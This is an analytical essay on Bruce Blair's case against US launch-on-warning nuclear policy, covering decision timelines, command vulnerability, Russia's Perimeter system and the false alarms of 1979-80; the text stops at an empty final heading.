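# Bruce Blair's Case Against Launch on Warning

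## What launch on warning is and who Bruce Blair was

Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an enemy attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States has had this option in its nuclear war plan since 1979, and Russia appears to have one too. Bruce Blair (1947–2020), a former Air Force missile launch officer, spent most of his career arguing that the practice leaves a president only minutes to decide and makes a nuclear war by mistake more likely. He used the phrase "hair-trigger alert", which American officials reject, to describe both missiles ready to fire within minutes and procedures that press leaders to decide quickly.

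### Forces, silos and sensors

The United States deploys its long-range nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, known together as the triad. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the current numbers. The Air Force has 400 Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), each with one warhead, and 450 underground silos to hold them, at bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. The Navy has 14 submarines that carry up to 20 Trident missiles each. The bombers are 20 B-2s and 74 B-52s. Most deployed warheads are on submarines. In a September 2022 count under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, submarine missiles held 981 of the 1,420 deployed warheads and ICBMs held 396.

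Submarines on patrol are very hard for an enemy to find, so the government regards them as the most survivable part of the force. Bombers can take off when a warning comes in and turn back if it proves false, but a missile cannot be recalled after launch.

The silos are the weak point because they do not move and an enemy knows where they are. Their survival depends on how many warheads the enemy can aim at them and how accurately. In the 1970s Soviet missiles became more accurate, and Soviet engineers learned to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. By December 1981 the Soviet Union had more than four ICBM warheads for every American silo, according to the Congressional Research Service (1981), and most Soviet weapons were in the megaton range. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, had already warned Congress of the trend. In a report quoted in the Heritage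 Foundation's *Insuring Survivability* (1980), he expected that within a year or two the Soviets could threaten most of the silos with a relatively small part of their ICBM force. If missiles cannot survive in their silos, one remedy is to launch them before the enemy's warheads arrive.

That remedy depends on seeing the attack early. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of rockets as they launch, and ground radars then track the missiles in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the rule of "dual phenomenology," under which the warning system draws on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. Whatever causes a false reading in one is therefore unlikely to cause one in the other. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps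 half that.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Senior officers may advise, but the president does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and the Congressional Research Service notes that neither can overrule the order. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing time for the warning and the launch procedures.

### What the terms mean

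A president who receives warning of an attack can fire at once or wait. Riding out the attack means waiting until enemy warheads have exploded before deciding how to retaliate. This removes any doubt about whether the attack is real, but the country would probably lose many of its ICBMs and perhaps the means of sending orders to the rest. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) argued that neither side could risk riding out an attack during the Cold War because their command systems were so fragile.

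"Launch under attack" has been used in two ways. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, used it to mean the same thing as launch on warning, which is a launch after an attack is detected and before the first warhead arrives. Blair pointed to a narrower use. Some top commanders held advance instructions for firing if they lost contact with the president. These instructions required them to wait until they had confirmation of an attack, though not until they saw massive destruction. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, called that delayed response launch under attack.

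U.S. officials have tended to reject the term "launch on warning" but accept "launch under attack". War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* quotes the State Department's statement that the United States "does not have a launch on warning doctrine". The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* quotes Robert Scher, an assistant secretary of defense under President Obama, defending "retaining the option to launch under attack". The two statements are compatible if a doctrine is a commitment to fire and an option is only a prepared choice. Blair disputed how free that choice would be in practice.

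An unwanted launch can be unauthorized or mistaken. In an unauthorized launch, someone without a lawful order, such as a rogue commander or an intruder in the communications network, fires a weapon. In a mistaken launch, a leader gives a genuine order in the false belief that an attack is under way. Codes, locks and two-person rules guard against unauthorized launches but not mistaken ones, because the officers who turn the keys are obeying a valid command. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* observes that past reforms aimed to prevent unauthorized launches, while the system gives priority to carrying out the president's decisions quickly. Launch on warning mainly affects the risk of a mistaken launch, although Blair worried about both kinds. Weapons accidents are a separate risk, because they can happen when nobody is trying to launch anything. In 1980 a dropped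 tool led to an explosion in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, that threw a 9-megaton warhead about a thousand feet into the air.

### How the United States acquired the option

The idea of launch on warning predates the equipment it requires. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower on science, told him that sensors able to detect Soviet missiles as they lifted off would give the United States time to fire its own before losing them. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that obtains and publishes declassified records, traces the policy from about that time. A National Security Council study from the same period questioned whether the United States should ever rely on a warning system alone to fire missiles it could not recall.

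Military planners had their own reasons to be interested in launch on warning. According to the National Security Archive, they found it unacceptable to retaliate only after absorbing a Soviet first strike, but striking first required advance intelligence that they would probably not have. Launching on warning was close to striking first and needed only a few minutes' notice.

In the early 1960s the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of large radars, began to provide about fifteen minutes of warning. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, told Senator John Stennis in 1961 that this would be enough time to assess the warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. McNamara is nonetheless known as an opponent of launch on warning, largely because of one anecdote. A witness recalled that McNamara was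 furious when General Bernard Schriever argued for warning satellites because they would make launch on warning possible. McNamara replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

This is a single recollection from an interview years later, but it fits McNamara's decision to turn down the satellites in August 1962. He cited their cost and their overlap with other systems, and added that hardened silos made early warning less important. If he expected the missiles to survive an attack, he had little need to fire them early.

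The missiles were soon fast enough to launch on warning. That autumn the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that, once on normal alert, all twenty Minutemen in the first group in Montana could be launched in thirty seconds. By 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command were calling "fire on warning" the best military answer to one Soviet tactic, in which missiles from submarines would explode above the silo fields to keep the Minutemen from launching. They also judged it "politically unacceptable", probably because it would have weakened the president's control.

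Defense Support Program warning satellites entered service in the early 1970s and extended the warning of a Soviet ICBM attack to nearly thirty minutes. Public statements about launch on warning (LOW) did not match training. In May 1970 the chief American arms negotiator, Gerard Smith, assured his Soviet counterparts that the secretary of defense hoped no administration would ever adopt it. Blair recalled that at his post in Montana he "practiced LOW a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974, and that the whole command system was geared to that timing. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders preferred to keep Moscow uncertain about whether the United States would launch on warning. The Pentagon also cancelled an Air Force plan to demonstrate the capability by firing a Minuteman from California on a satellite's signal.

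Exactly when US planners believed they could launch on warning remains classified, and Blair thought the capability had evolved gradually. In 1978 a Pentagon study for the Carter administration concluded that launching under attack might help deter the Soviets but was no substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. According to the study, the president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Defense Secretary Harold Brown accepted the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, to be ready in 1981 or 1982. It became a formal option sooner, on October 1, 1979, when a version that used only Minuteman missiles was added to the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US nuclear war plan.

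A week later William Odom, a military officer on the White House national security staff, asked his superior Zbigniew Brzezinski to have the option removed. In the White House memorandum *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), Odom called it "most unwise". He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack, and that the Soviets would very likely attack and disable it anyway. The option targeted empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets, and Odom could not see what it would achieve beyond provoking a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes afterwards, explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the second strike's warheads. News of the option might also leak, and the option would fit poorly with a professed policy of controlling escalation.

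One objection to the point about empty silos is that most Soviet silos would still have been full when the American missiles took off, if Brown was right that the Soviets needed only a small part of their ICBM force for the attack. But the Soviets might have launched the remaining missiles before the American warheads arrived. Carter had received intelligence that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes, and the warheads would have needed around half an hour to reach their targets. Odom's point about the reliability of warning became relevant almost at once. On November 9, 1979, a false report of a Soviet attack appeared at the North American air defense command, and the new satellites helped to show that it was wrong.

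The memorandum probably never got further than Brzezinski. During the 1980s, planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it also called for leaving Soviet planners unsure how the United States would respond to a warning. Later presidents have kept the option. The Soviet side is much less well documented. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian posture as warning systems improved, and remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 suggest the same about Russia today.

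### Blair's career

Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974. As a launch control officer at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, he worked 24-hour shifts in an underground bunker, where he was in charge of 10 Minuteman II missiles and had backup responsibility for 40 more. He later supported the airborne command posts that could launch the missiles if the bunkers were lost. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Nixon administration put his missiles on higher alert as a signal to Moscow, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Bruce G. Blair, Acclaimed Expert on the Risks of Nuclear War* (2020). After the Air Force, he began a doctorate in operations research at Yale, left for five years to work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and finished in 1984 with a thesis on the command and control of US nuclear forces. Brookings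 published it as *Strategic Command and Control* (1985).

By then Blair had also led a secret study on the same subject for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. It examined whether a surprise Soviet strike could cut the president off from the forces. When the draft went to the Pentagon for a classification review in 1986, officials there raised its classification so high that Blair, who had a top-secret clearance, could no longer read his own work. They then collected the copies and burned them. One senior officer called it "the single most dangerous document I have ever seen", according to Time's *Dangerous Document*. The National Security Archive has looked for a surviving copy but has not found one. The affair gave Blair's warnings some authority and suggests that the Pentagon took the study seriously, but no outsider can check what was in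 it. The Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon*, an editorial from the time, pointed out that Blair and others had already reached the same conclusion, in less detail, in books on public sale.

Blair spent most of the next decade and a half at Brookings, where he wrote *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), drawing on talks with Russian launch officers, and *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* (1995). In 1999 he won a MacArthur Fellowship and used the money to set up the World Security Institute, a research and news organization. In 2007 he co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, and he recruited former officials and commanders from dozens of countries to join it. One was General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, the successor to the command Blair had served under. In 2013 Blair joined Princeton University's Program on Science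 and Global Security. His last major study, *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (2018), written with Jessica Sleight and Emma Claire Foley, set out an alternative to the government's nuclear policy. He died in July 2020, six months after publishing an article on presidents and the nuclear posture.

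## Blair's argument that the system rushes presidents toward launch

Blair argued that a president who heard of an incoming attack would have only minutes to decide, and that nearly everything in the procedure would push the president toward launching. He set this out most fully in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* (2007), written four days after an American diplomat, Christina Rocca, told a United Nations committee that US nuclear forces had never been on hair-trigger alert.

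### From the first signal to the launch

The sequence begins when a satellite or radar picks up something that might be a missile. Blair wrote that this happens almost daily, because the sensors also react to space launches, weapons tests, aircraft afterburners, wildfires and sunlight reflected from clouds. Crews at the warning center in Colorado have about three minutes from the first data to give a preliminary judgment. If they think an attack may be under way, the president and senior advisers join an emergency conference. The duty officer at Strategic Command in Omaha then takes about 30 seconds to describe the attack, the possible responses and their likely consequences. The president typically has twelve minutes to decide, and much less in extreme conditions.

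When the launch crews receive the order, they take keys and codes from their safes, check the codes in the order against their own, enter the number of a war plan and the code that arms the warheads, and turn the keys. Blair put the time for this at one to two minutes for the Minuteman force. Submarines on alert patrol need about twelve minutes.

He later revised some of these numbers. In written testimony published in the House Armed Services Committee's *Outside Perspectives on Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Posture Update* (2019), he estimated that the president would have five to twelve minutes, that the Pentagon would need a couple of minutes to prepare and send the order, and that the whole process would take about 20 minutes. A year earlier, he had told Louis Jacobson in *Q&A* (2018) that the president would have "roughly six minutes".

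The table shows how much time these figures allow for the decision. The calculation assumes that the Minutemen must leave their silos before the first enemy warhead lands, and it uses the longer of Blair's two firing times.

| Minutes | Attack by ICBMs | Attack by submarine missiles | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time of the enemy missile | 30 | 15 | Blair, 2007 |
| Assessing the sensor report | 3 | 3 | Blair, 2007 |
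| Briefing the president | ½ | ½ | Blair, 2007 |
| Preparing and sending the order | 2 | 2 | Blair's 2019 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee |
| Firing the Minutemen | 2 | 2 | Blair, 2007 |
| Left for everything else | 22½ | 7½ | Arithmetic |
| Left after a twelve-minute decision | 10½ | 4½ too few | Arithmetic |

"Everything else" covers detecting the launch, assembling the conference, making the decision and getting the missiles clear of their silos. In an ICBM attack, a president could take the full twelve minutes and still have about ten left. Twelve minutes would be too long in an attack from submarines near the coast, because the detection, the conference and the decision must all fit within seven and a half minutes. That limit probably explains why Blair's later estimates run as low as five or six minutes. If the submarine missiles were aimed at Washington instead of the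 silos, the president would gain two minutes, because only the order would have to get out before they landed.

In the worst case, a president would have no time to decide. Blair's 2014 review cited President Reagan's memoirs, which gave a flight time of six minutes for missiles launched from Soviet submarines off the American coast. Assessment, briefing and transmission alone would take five and a half minutes. Blair concluded that such an attack could have destroyed Washington before anyone notified the president, which was one of his reasons for considering launch on warning impractical as well as dangerous.

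### Why the haste comes from command

Submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos, so they do not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land, but they do need an order to fire. In his 2019 testimony, Blair wrote that the vulnerability of the command system that would send it had caused more instability throughout the Cold War than the vulnerability of the weapons, and was largely responsible for the reliance on launch on warning and for the compressed timetable. A small number of warheads could kill the leaders or cut their communications, leaving thousands of weapons intact with nobody to direct them. Blair expected even the 2019 system to collapse within about 24 hours of a large nuclear and cyber attack, while the submarines could stay at sea for months.

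A president who doubts that any order will get through after the first explosions has a strong reason to send one beforehand. That reason is much stronger than the threat to the silos alone, because a president could accept the loss of the ICBMs and retaliate from the sea.

In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) attributed the American posture to the vulnerability of both silos and command. Blair also blamed the goals that military planners had set themselves. In his 1995 book, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *De-MIRVing Submarines Cuts the Nuclear Gordian Knot* (1998), he reported that planners generally wanted to be able to destroy at least 70 to 90 percent of the targets in each category. The forces on everyday alert would destroy 47 percent of the target list if they rode out an attack, and 66 percent if the ICBMs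 were launched on warning.

The list had 2,500 targets in 1995, so 47 percent is nearly 1,200. By the planners' standard, retaliation on that scale was a failure, although most people would call it devastating. That standard made early launch look necessary when deterrence may not have required it.

Blair described the resulting process as "quasi-automatic". The president, not a computer, would still have to give the order, but he would be following a script that other people had written. He would choose among prepared options after a briefing from a single officer, while crews down the chain worked through checklists. Blair called this "going to war by checklist". He told the committee that in exercises, commanders typically "jammed" the person playing the president, pressing for quick approval of a counterstrike.

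General George Lee Butler, who commanded the US strategic forces in the early 1990s, gave a similar account in an interview with the writer Jonathan Schell. Official policy assumed that the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but Butler said that the operational side never accepted this. It built a system that would, in words Blair quoted, "drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Butler is Blair's best witness because he had run that system, although by then he also favored taking weapons off alert. But "invariably" is a prediction, because by Blair's own account no Cold War false alarm reached an American president, so nobody knows how a president would have behaved under the pressure.

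### Russia's shorter clock and the Dead Hand

Russian leaders had even less time. Blair and colleagues estimated that they had under 15 minutes for the whole response, because American, British and French submarines cruised only about 2,000 miles from Moscow. In congressional testimony that March, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997), Blair allowed three or four minutes each for detecting an attack and deciding how to respond. That leaves seven to nine for transmitting the order and firing. Some of the missiles on alert were aboard submarines in port, and even the fastest of their crews would barely have met the deadline. The crews needed 9 to 15 minutes to fire after receiving the order, according to *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper Blair wrote for a congressional commission on missile threats.

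Russia accepted this schedule because it could hide so little of its force. In 1997 it typically kept two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and left nearly all its truck-mounted missiles in garages. The General Staff, Russia's top military command, apparently feared that only tens of missiles would survive an American first strike.

Soviet engineers had also prepared for a strike that killed the leaders before they could act. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and Blair's longtime co-author, recalled in the *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) that Valery Yarynich, a command expert from the General Staff, told Blair about a system named Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand". Blair had explained how it worked in a New York Times article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). In a crisis, the General Staff would send a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes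 that unlock the missiles. If the station's instruments then detected both a loss of contact with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the equipment would form a launch order and transmit it to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting a signal that fired the missiles below without any action by their crews. A small team at the station had to carry out some mechanical steps, but the rest was automatic.

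The Soviets tested the chain on November 13, 1984. A command rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew toward Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

Von Hippel considers the Dead Hand less of a hair trigger than American launch on warning, because it must detect nuclear explosions before launching. A misread radar track or a glint of sunlight cannot meet that condition. The system also gives a leader who receives an unclear warning a reason to wait. He can have the General Staff activate Perimeter, knowing that retaliation will follow even if he dies.

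Blair came to describe it in much the same way. In 1993 he called it a "doomsday machine" and wrote that nobody could know the risk of its launching weapons by accident. Four years later he told Congress that the Russians had adopted it to reduce the danger of launching on a false warning, though he still regarded launch on warning as their main plan.

The comparison with launch on warning applies only to errors in the warning system. The Dead Hand itself could also make errors, and RAND, the American research organization, lists a false report of an attack from the system as one of three ways an unintended nuclear war could start. Accounts also differ on how automatic it was. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a system that passed launch authority to a lower-level official when contact with the leadership failed. That would make it similar to the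 American practice of giving some commanders advance authority to fire, which Blair pointed out took effect under much the same conditions.

### What officials deny

Rocca told the United Nations that American forces "are not and have never been" on hair-trigger alert, that their posture gives the president "maximum decision time and flexibility", and that rigorous safeguards prevent accidental or unauthorized launch. Blair called the first two claims wrong and the third misleading. He also quoted George W. Bush, whose administration Rocca represented. As a candidate in 2000, Bush had said that the United States should take as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status".

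Blair and his critics disagree partly about what "hair-trigger" means. Blair told the House committee that it means the missiles are armed, fueled and targeted, and will fire as soon as they receive three short bursts of computer code. He said it also means that a warning sets off a rushed procedure with no deliberation. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, dismissed the term as "not a thing", according to the Heritage Foundation. Richard argued that, by that logic, every car parked in a driveway is on hair-trigger alert too, even though cars do not drive off by themselves.

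The car analogy addresses the fear that a missile could launch without an order. Blair was more worried about a proper order based on bad information, which the analogy does not address. Neither side disputes that the missiles are ready to launch quickly. The Heritage Foundation's commentary accepts that they can launch within minutes of an order, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) notes that the military's own labels for this status include "high alert" and "prompt-launch".

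The word "reliance" is also ambiguous. Franklin Miller, who made nuclear policy at the Pentagon and the White House for most of three decades, testified alongside Blair in 2019. He said that planners had long ago given the president the option of launching the ICBMs early, "but our deterrent does not rely on launch on warning." An enemy would need at least 400 to 800 warheads to destroy 400 silos, and Miller thought the certainty of a massive response was enough to deter such an attack. Blair was talking about operations when, in his 1993 book, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, he called launch on warning the "cornerstone" of American operational plans and described retaliation after riding out an attack as one of the great myths of the nuclear age. Miller and Blair could both be right, since the submarines alone might deter an enemy even while American crews trained and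 planned to fire the ICBMs early.

Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear planning, NSDD-13, contains support for both Miller and Blair. Its rule against relying on irrevocable launches, which left bombers free to take off on warning, supports Miller. But the directive, titled *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, also declared that the United States and its allies "must prevail" if attacked with nuclear weapons. In 1993 Blair called this an absurd basis for planning because it assumed that a country could fight and win a long nuclear war. Prevailing requires destroying a great many enemy weapons, and planners can assign more warheads to that task if the ICBMs launch before they are hit.

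In *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis doubted that "hair trigger" was a helpful phrase and pointed out that official policy was not to rely on launch on warning. But he thought Blair was right to worry about how the command system would perform under great stress, and he recommended Blair's argument that the system's limits created a strong bias toward launch on warning "in fact, if not policy".

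There is also a factual dispute over whether a president could wait. The Heritage Foundation maintains that he could wait until warheads exploded and still retaliate, and that waiting would be better if the data were unclear. Blair doubted that the command system would survive long enough. Rocca's "maximum decision time" also depends on whether that system would survive. Twelve minutes may well be the most that the present arrangements allow, but a command system that could survive an attack would allow far more.

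Outsiders can't settle this because the relevant information is secret. Miller's testimony, however, helps Blair's case more than it hurts it. Miller did not deny that the command system was weak, though he drew a different conclusion from that weakness than Blair did. He listed the system among the parts of the deterrent that had outlived their intended service lives, and he wanted a modern and resilient replacement.

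### How the diagnosis changed

Blair changed his explanation of what made the posture dangerous several times, but the timetable remained central to it. In the 1980s he concentrated on the American command system and how easily a Soviet strike could disable it. After the Soviet Union broke up, he turned to Russia. In March 1997 he testified to Congress that Russian control over nuclear weapons was "tottering on the brink of collapse", and that this danger vastly exceeded that of a deliberate Russian attack.

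Blair had considerable evidence of the decay. He and his colleagues reported that only a third of Russia's modern warning radars worked and that at least two of the nine positions in its warning satellite network were empty. Utility companies had cut off power to nuclear installations over unpaid bills. Thieves looking for copper had disrupted operations at nuclear weapons centers seven times in the fall of 1996. Control equipment sometimes switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but by Blair's account the Russian General Staff could reverse this in ten seconds.

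Blair thought it reasonable to expect a catastrophic failure of Russian command. None came, so his prediction was too pessimistic, but his claim about decision time did not depend on it. By 2007 he acknowledged some upgrades to the Russian warning system, though he still thought it more prone to false alarms than during the Cold War. He also conceded that better relations made both sides more inclined to doubt a warning.

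In the 2000s Blair also warned that terrorists and hackers might exploit weaknesses in the control systems. He cited a secret Pentagon investigation in the 1990s that, by his account, found hackers could take over the main radio transmitter that sends launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an order that arrived unexpectedly. The Air Force did not adopt this safeguard for its Minuteman crews because it feared they would lose their missiles in a surprise attack if they delayed.

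By 2019 Blair was also warning that an intruder might corrupt the early-warning data. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that artificial intelligence might help operators rule out false alarms, but that inaccurate assessments and too much trust in automated systems could introduce new errors.

In his last years, Blair focused more on the purposes of the war plan and on the president's sole authority to order an attack. He told the House Armed Services Committee that planners still prepared to fight and prevail in a nuclear war by destroying the other side's weapons. He estimated that the plans covered 905 primary targets in Russia, China and North Korea, and that about half were leadership sites and industries that sustain a war. He argued that the ability to destroy that half would deter any rational enemy, and that submarines could do it without hurrying. At the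 same hearing, Miller rejected the label "warfighting" and argued that the United States threatens enemy forces for deterrence, because enemy leaders value them.

Blair's concern with sole authority was newer. He told Jacobson that in earlier decades "not many of us concerned ourselves with the rationality of the leadership", and that Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un had changed this. This concern differed from his original argument, which was about a sensible president with too little time and poor information. A president who wants to strike first doesn't need a warning, and more time to decide would not stop him.

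## The false alarms and what they show

The danger of a mistaken launch depends on how often the warning system produces false reports, how far up the chain of command they go and what stops them. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are unusually well documented because two senators investigated them and the government has since declassified many of its papers about them.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described three levels of conference call for assessing a warning. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts examine an odd signal. If the commander of NORAD (the US-Canadian command that runs the warning center in Colorado) sees a possible threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, join a threat assessment conference. The president joins at the third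 level, the missile attack conference.

A count of false alarms means little unless it includes the level they reached. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about signals that might have indicated a threat to North America. Four alarms reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told President Carter of only seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's commander had placed no confidence in any of them.

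### A falling rocket and an exercise that looked real

The first of the four false alarms came on October 3, 1979, two days after launch under attack entered the war plan. A West Coast radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom joined the call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski it was "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

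The Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called Brzezinski and Defense Secretary Harold Brown. He held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom added that he could have put Carter on the line instantly, but that Carter would have had only "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made". Within days Odom was asking for the new option to be removed.

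The alarm of November 9 looked far worse. According to the National Security Archive, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, and screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed about 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Brown's explanation of the incident to Brzezinski for Carter. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the display did not match the sensors. It showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. Brown told Carter that the incident caused him "real concern", but he judged the system "fundamentally sound" because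 people had caught the machine's mistake.

Blair drew the opposite lesson from the same minutes. In a note to his 2007 rebuttal, he wrote that crews in the two major American false alarms needed eight minutes instead of the prescribed three to sort out contradictory signals, and that their superiors relieved them of duty both times. He attributed one alarm to human error and the other to a computer malfunction. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, measured from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way. Brown's shorter figure probably marks when the conference stopped believing the display.

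Five extra minutes would matter little in an ICBM attack, but in an attack by submarines near the coast they would cut the time left for the conference and the decision from at most seven and a half minutes to at most two and a half. If Blair was right about the dismissals, they also gave later crews a reason to value speed over certainty.

Popular accounts make the November alarm more dramatic than the declassified papers do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews ran to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear forces raised their alert level. He had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he was writing a top-secret memorandum to his own president. Bomber crews did run to their planes during the false alarms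 of the following June, so the later accounts may have merged the November and June events.

Nobody established exactly what went wrong. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure or tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

### The 46-cent chip

A faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents caused the next alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos.

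On June 3, 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. Controllers called NORAD, whose screens showed no missiles because they received their data by another route. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes the rest of the sequence. After six minutes, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 ICBMs. After twelve, false missiles appeared on displays at the Pentagon, followed by 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. The alarm reached the level of a threat assessment conference and lasted 32 minutes. Three days later, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the error recurred and bomber crews started their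 engines again.

Officers doubted these warnings from the beginning. The satellites and radars reported no missiles, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were receiving different information. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, with many steps remaining before any attack. They called the controllers "quite effective" and mentioned no dismissals. Blair's eight minutes are also hard to reconcile with the June timeline, since the doubts came sooner and the formal all-clear much later.

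The senators were less comfortable with what they described as "an air of confusion" after everyone knew the data were wrong. They asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology from the National Security Archive, records that the Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles near the end of the alarm.

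NORAD changed the format of its test message and gave its staff their first display of what they were sending. Brown was more worried than he had been in November. He called the situation "very serious" and feared that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

Odom went further in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, comparing the American war plan to those of Germany and Russia in 1914, which nobody could reverse once they began. He wanted a command system that could ride out a large attack and let the president respond "at a time of our choosing" instead of in the minutes NORAD could provide. Blair later spent decades making much the same case in public.

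### Did officials nearly wake Carter?

The best-known story from these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes his account. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide. He was convinced that the United States had to strike back, but he asked for confirmation and told Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off. Odom called again to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems had detected nothing.

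Gates blamed exercise tapes, which would place the call in November 1979. Kimball (2019), the head of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980, and the details fit June better. The false displays in June showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 more, whereas the November display showed about 1,400. The June alarm also lasted long enough for three calls, and Odom is known to have listened to that night's conference.

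If the call to Brzezinski did come in June, it weakens the argument that human judgment contained the error. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were false, yet Brzezinski was still preparing to wake the president. The alarming numbers would then have reached the White House faster than the doubts about them.

The story is secondhand, but it does not contradict Blair's 2019 testimony that no Cold War false alarm reached an American president. The senators' finding that no missile attack conference had ever met supports him up to 1980. In a message quoted alongside Odom in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev objected that, according to reports, nobody had told Carter or Brown about the November alarm.

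Blair also said that ambiguous missile threats had reached presidents several times in the ten years before his testimony. This may be his most important claim about recent practice, but it is hard to check because no declassified record comparable to the 1979 and 1980 papers covers those years. Ambiguous threats are also a broader category than false alarms, since they could include a real missile whose destination was unclear for a few minutes. Such a case would test the president's judgment, but under far less pressure than 1,400 missiles on a screen would create.

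### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

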